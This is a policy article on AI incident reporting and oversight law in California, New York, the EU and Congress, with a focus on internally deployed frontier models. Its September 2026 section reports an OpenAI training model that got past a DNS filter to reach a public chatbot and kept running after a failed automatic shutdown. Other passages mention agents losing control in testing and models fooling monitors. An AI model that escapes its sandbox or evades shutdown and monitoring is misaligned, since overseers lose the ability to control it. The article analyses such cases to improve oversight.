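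Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

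California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI over the attack under the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If the figure is right, the state learned of it from an investigation that followed a public scandal, at least seven months after its reporting law took effect.

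### Models that never leave the company

The circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe is worst for a model that only employees use. To show that the law applies, a regulator may need to know how much computing power went into the model, what the model can do and how the company uses it. But the regulator can demand those facts only if it already knows that the law covers the company.

New York partly solves this by making large developers identify themselves before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. California has no such register. That may matter less than Kwon and Casper suggest, because so few companies can afford to train frontier models that any regulator could name most of them. It is much harder to find out which models those companies run internally, and New York's register won't list those models.

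The EU's notice concerns a particular model, so it could fill more of this gap, but it is unclear whether the Act covers models used only internally. Kwon and Casper think it usually does. They point to a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) under which a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a working system. But the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps write the code for its successor might or might not be exempt.

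The two state laws require developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Kwon and Casper also worry about gradual change. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. The company may consider each change too small to disclose, although by March the model can do far more than the one it assessed.

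Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duties on what a model does, such as work that the company depends on or that involves access to sensitive systems. Regulators would still have to rely on the company to describe that work. A limit on the total computing power a model uses internally would be easier to verify, but it could miss a dangerous model that uses little computing power. They also propose that companies hand over the test data behind their summaries, and that regulators be able to block public releases by a company that breaks the rules on internal use.

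Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions for developers to answer. They include models that are also on public sale if the company uses them for sensitive internal work, such as training or testing other models. The questions fall into four groups:

- Capabilities: how the model differs from the public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research skills, and what share of the company's internal computing it uses.
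- Usage: which tasks it does, whether it works without human direction for seconds, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training system a human expert reviews.
- Safety measures: how the company monitors the model, and whether it has checked if the model can fool the monitors.
- Governance: which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it will do if the model misbehaves.

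The public would get a summary, and regulators would get the sensitive details. Companies would report test scores with each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues accept that the answers could reveal business plans, help a model evade its monitors or push competitors to automate their own research faster. Delays and confidential channels would reduce these risks. The question about human review looks especially useful, because an official can compare answers from one quarter to the next without understanding the model's design.

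### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model was practising search tasks in a training run where it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model reached a public chatbot by finding a gap in the filter on the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use.

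Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It published an account within a week. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that work resumed on October 1.

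Officials would want to know about an event like this, because a control and its backup both failed and nobody outside the company could examine the model. But few of the legal duties clearly applied to it.

| Duty | Deadline, counting from September 20 | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| New York incident report | September 23 | No, the law was not yet in force |
| EU report of a cybersecurity breach | September 25 | Doubtful, because the model was not on the market and reaching a public chatbot may not be a serious breach |
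| California incident report | October 5 | Probably not |
| California summary of internal risks | The next quarterly summary | Probably, if training counts as internal use |
| Federal report | None | No such duty existed |

Whether California law required OpenAI to report the incident depends on the rule about deception. The exception for tests would not have helped OpenAI, because this was a training run. But no one is known to have been hurt, and using a gap in a filter is not clearly the same as deceiving the developer. The state would also have had to show that the incident greatly increased the risk of catastrophe. Even if the duty applied, the deadline fell four days after OpenAI resumed training.

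It is not publicly known which authorities OpenAI told, or whether it told any before publishing its account. The White House's AI task force did not ask developers to report rogue behaviour until October.

A quarterly summary written the day before the incident would probably have misled its readers. OpenAI wrote that its safety case, the argument for why the training was safe, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. It did, but detection did not stop the model. Even an honest summary would have repeated both assumptions to the state. Officials can learn from such reports what a developer believes about its controls, but someone has to test the controls to find out whether they work.

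In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models with no live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. No outside authority is known to have required either change.

### Stronger rules in California and Congress

Two days before the incident, Newsom had ordered state agencies to work on tougher rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. The resulting recommendations appeared on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists them as including wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and use, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build its own successors.

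None of this is law yet. California bills usually take effect the following January, unless two-thirds of legislators agree to make them urgent (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A bill passed in 2027 would then start in 2028. The US Justice Department also has a task force that challenges state AI laws, including California's.

As of December 4, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they demand:

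- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before it releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

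Approval before release would have given Anthropic a clear answer about Fable 5 in June. It would have done little about the September incident, because OpenAI was not releasing the research model. Government evaluators inside the company could have asked that day why the shutdown had failed, instead of reading about it in a report. They would also reduce the circular problem that a government must know a model exists before it can ask about it.

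This depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded, according to Mission Local. A law could give government evaluators the right to ask about a company's response. But Congress would also have to fund enough specialists, and companies would worry about officials passing trade secrets to their competitors. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would have begun in mid-2028.

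### Laws compared with voluntary agreements

A legal duty specifies who must receive a report and by when, and it applies even to companies that would rather not cooperate. A company that misses a 72-hour deadline has much less room to argue than Google had over Gemini 2.5. Rivals can also see that they face the same rules, which they could not see when officials treated Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 so differently.

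These laws don't always treat equally capable models equally, though. Thresholds based on training compute can miss a smaller model that becomes dangerous when it is run with a lot of compute. California's revenue test exempts a new company with low revenue from the stricter duties, even if its model is as capable as OpenAI's.

The slowness of legislation is a more serious problem. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules on frontier models until more than five years later. California moved faster. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, but the Hugging Face attack seven months later fell outside the law's definition of an incident.

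Compliance can also become a matter of paperwork. SB 53 makes large developers follow frameworks that they write themselves. This rewards vague promises, because a developer that promises less is safer from complaints like the two made against OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI disputed an earlier claim that it broke the law.

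*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for better rules later. It argues that companies know most about their own models and should design their own precautions, while the state checks their claims. This arrangement is reasonable as long as the state can check them, but SB 53 provides no independent verification, and the auditing law California has added is voluntary for developers.

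Voluntary work has produced deeper knowledge than any of these reports. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day of CAISI's warning, while California's law would have allowed 15 days just to report an incident. But testers learn only about the systems a developer shows them, and as far as is publicly known, no government had tested the September model.

The most useful change to the existing laws would be a small one, requiring developers to report every loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, including those in training and testing, whether or not anyone was hurt. Some reports would be trivial, and an emergency office without AI specialists would struggle to tell which. It could pass the reports to CAISI, since SB 53 already lets California share incident reports with the federal government. If OpenAI did lose control more than 80 times, it would have had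 to write a short report each time, a modest amount of work for a company of its size.
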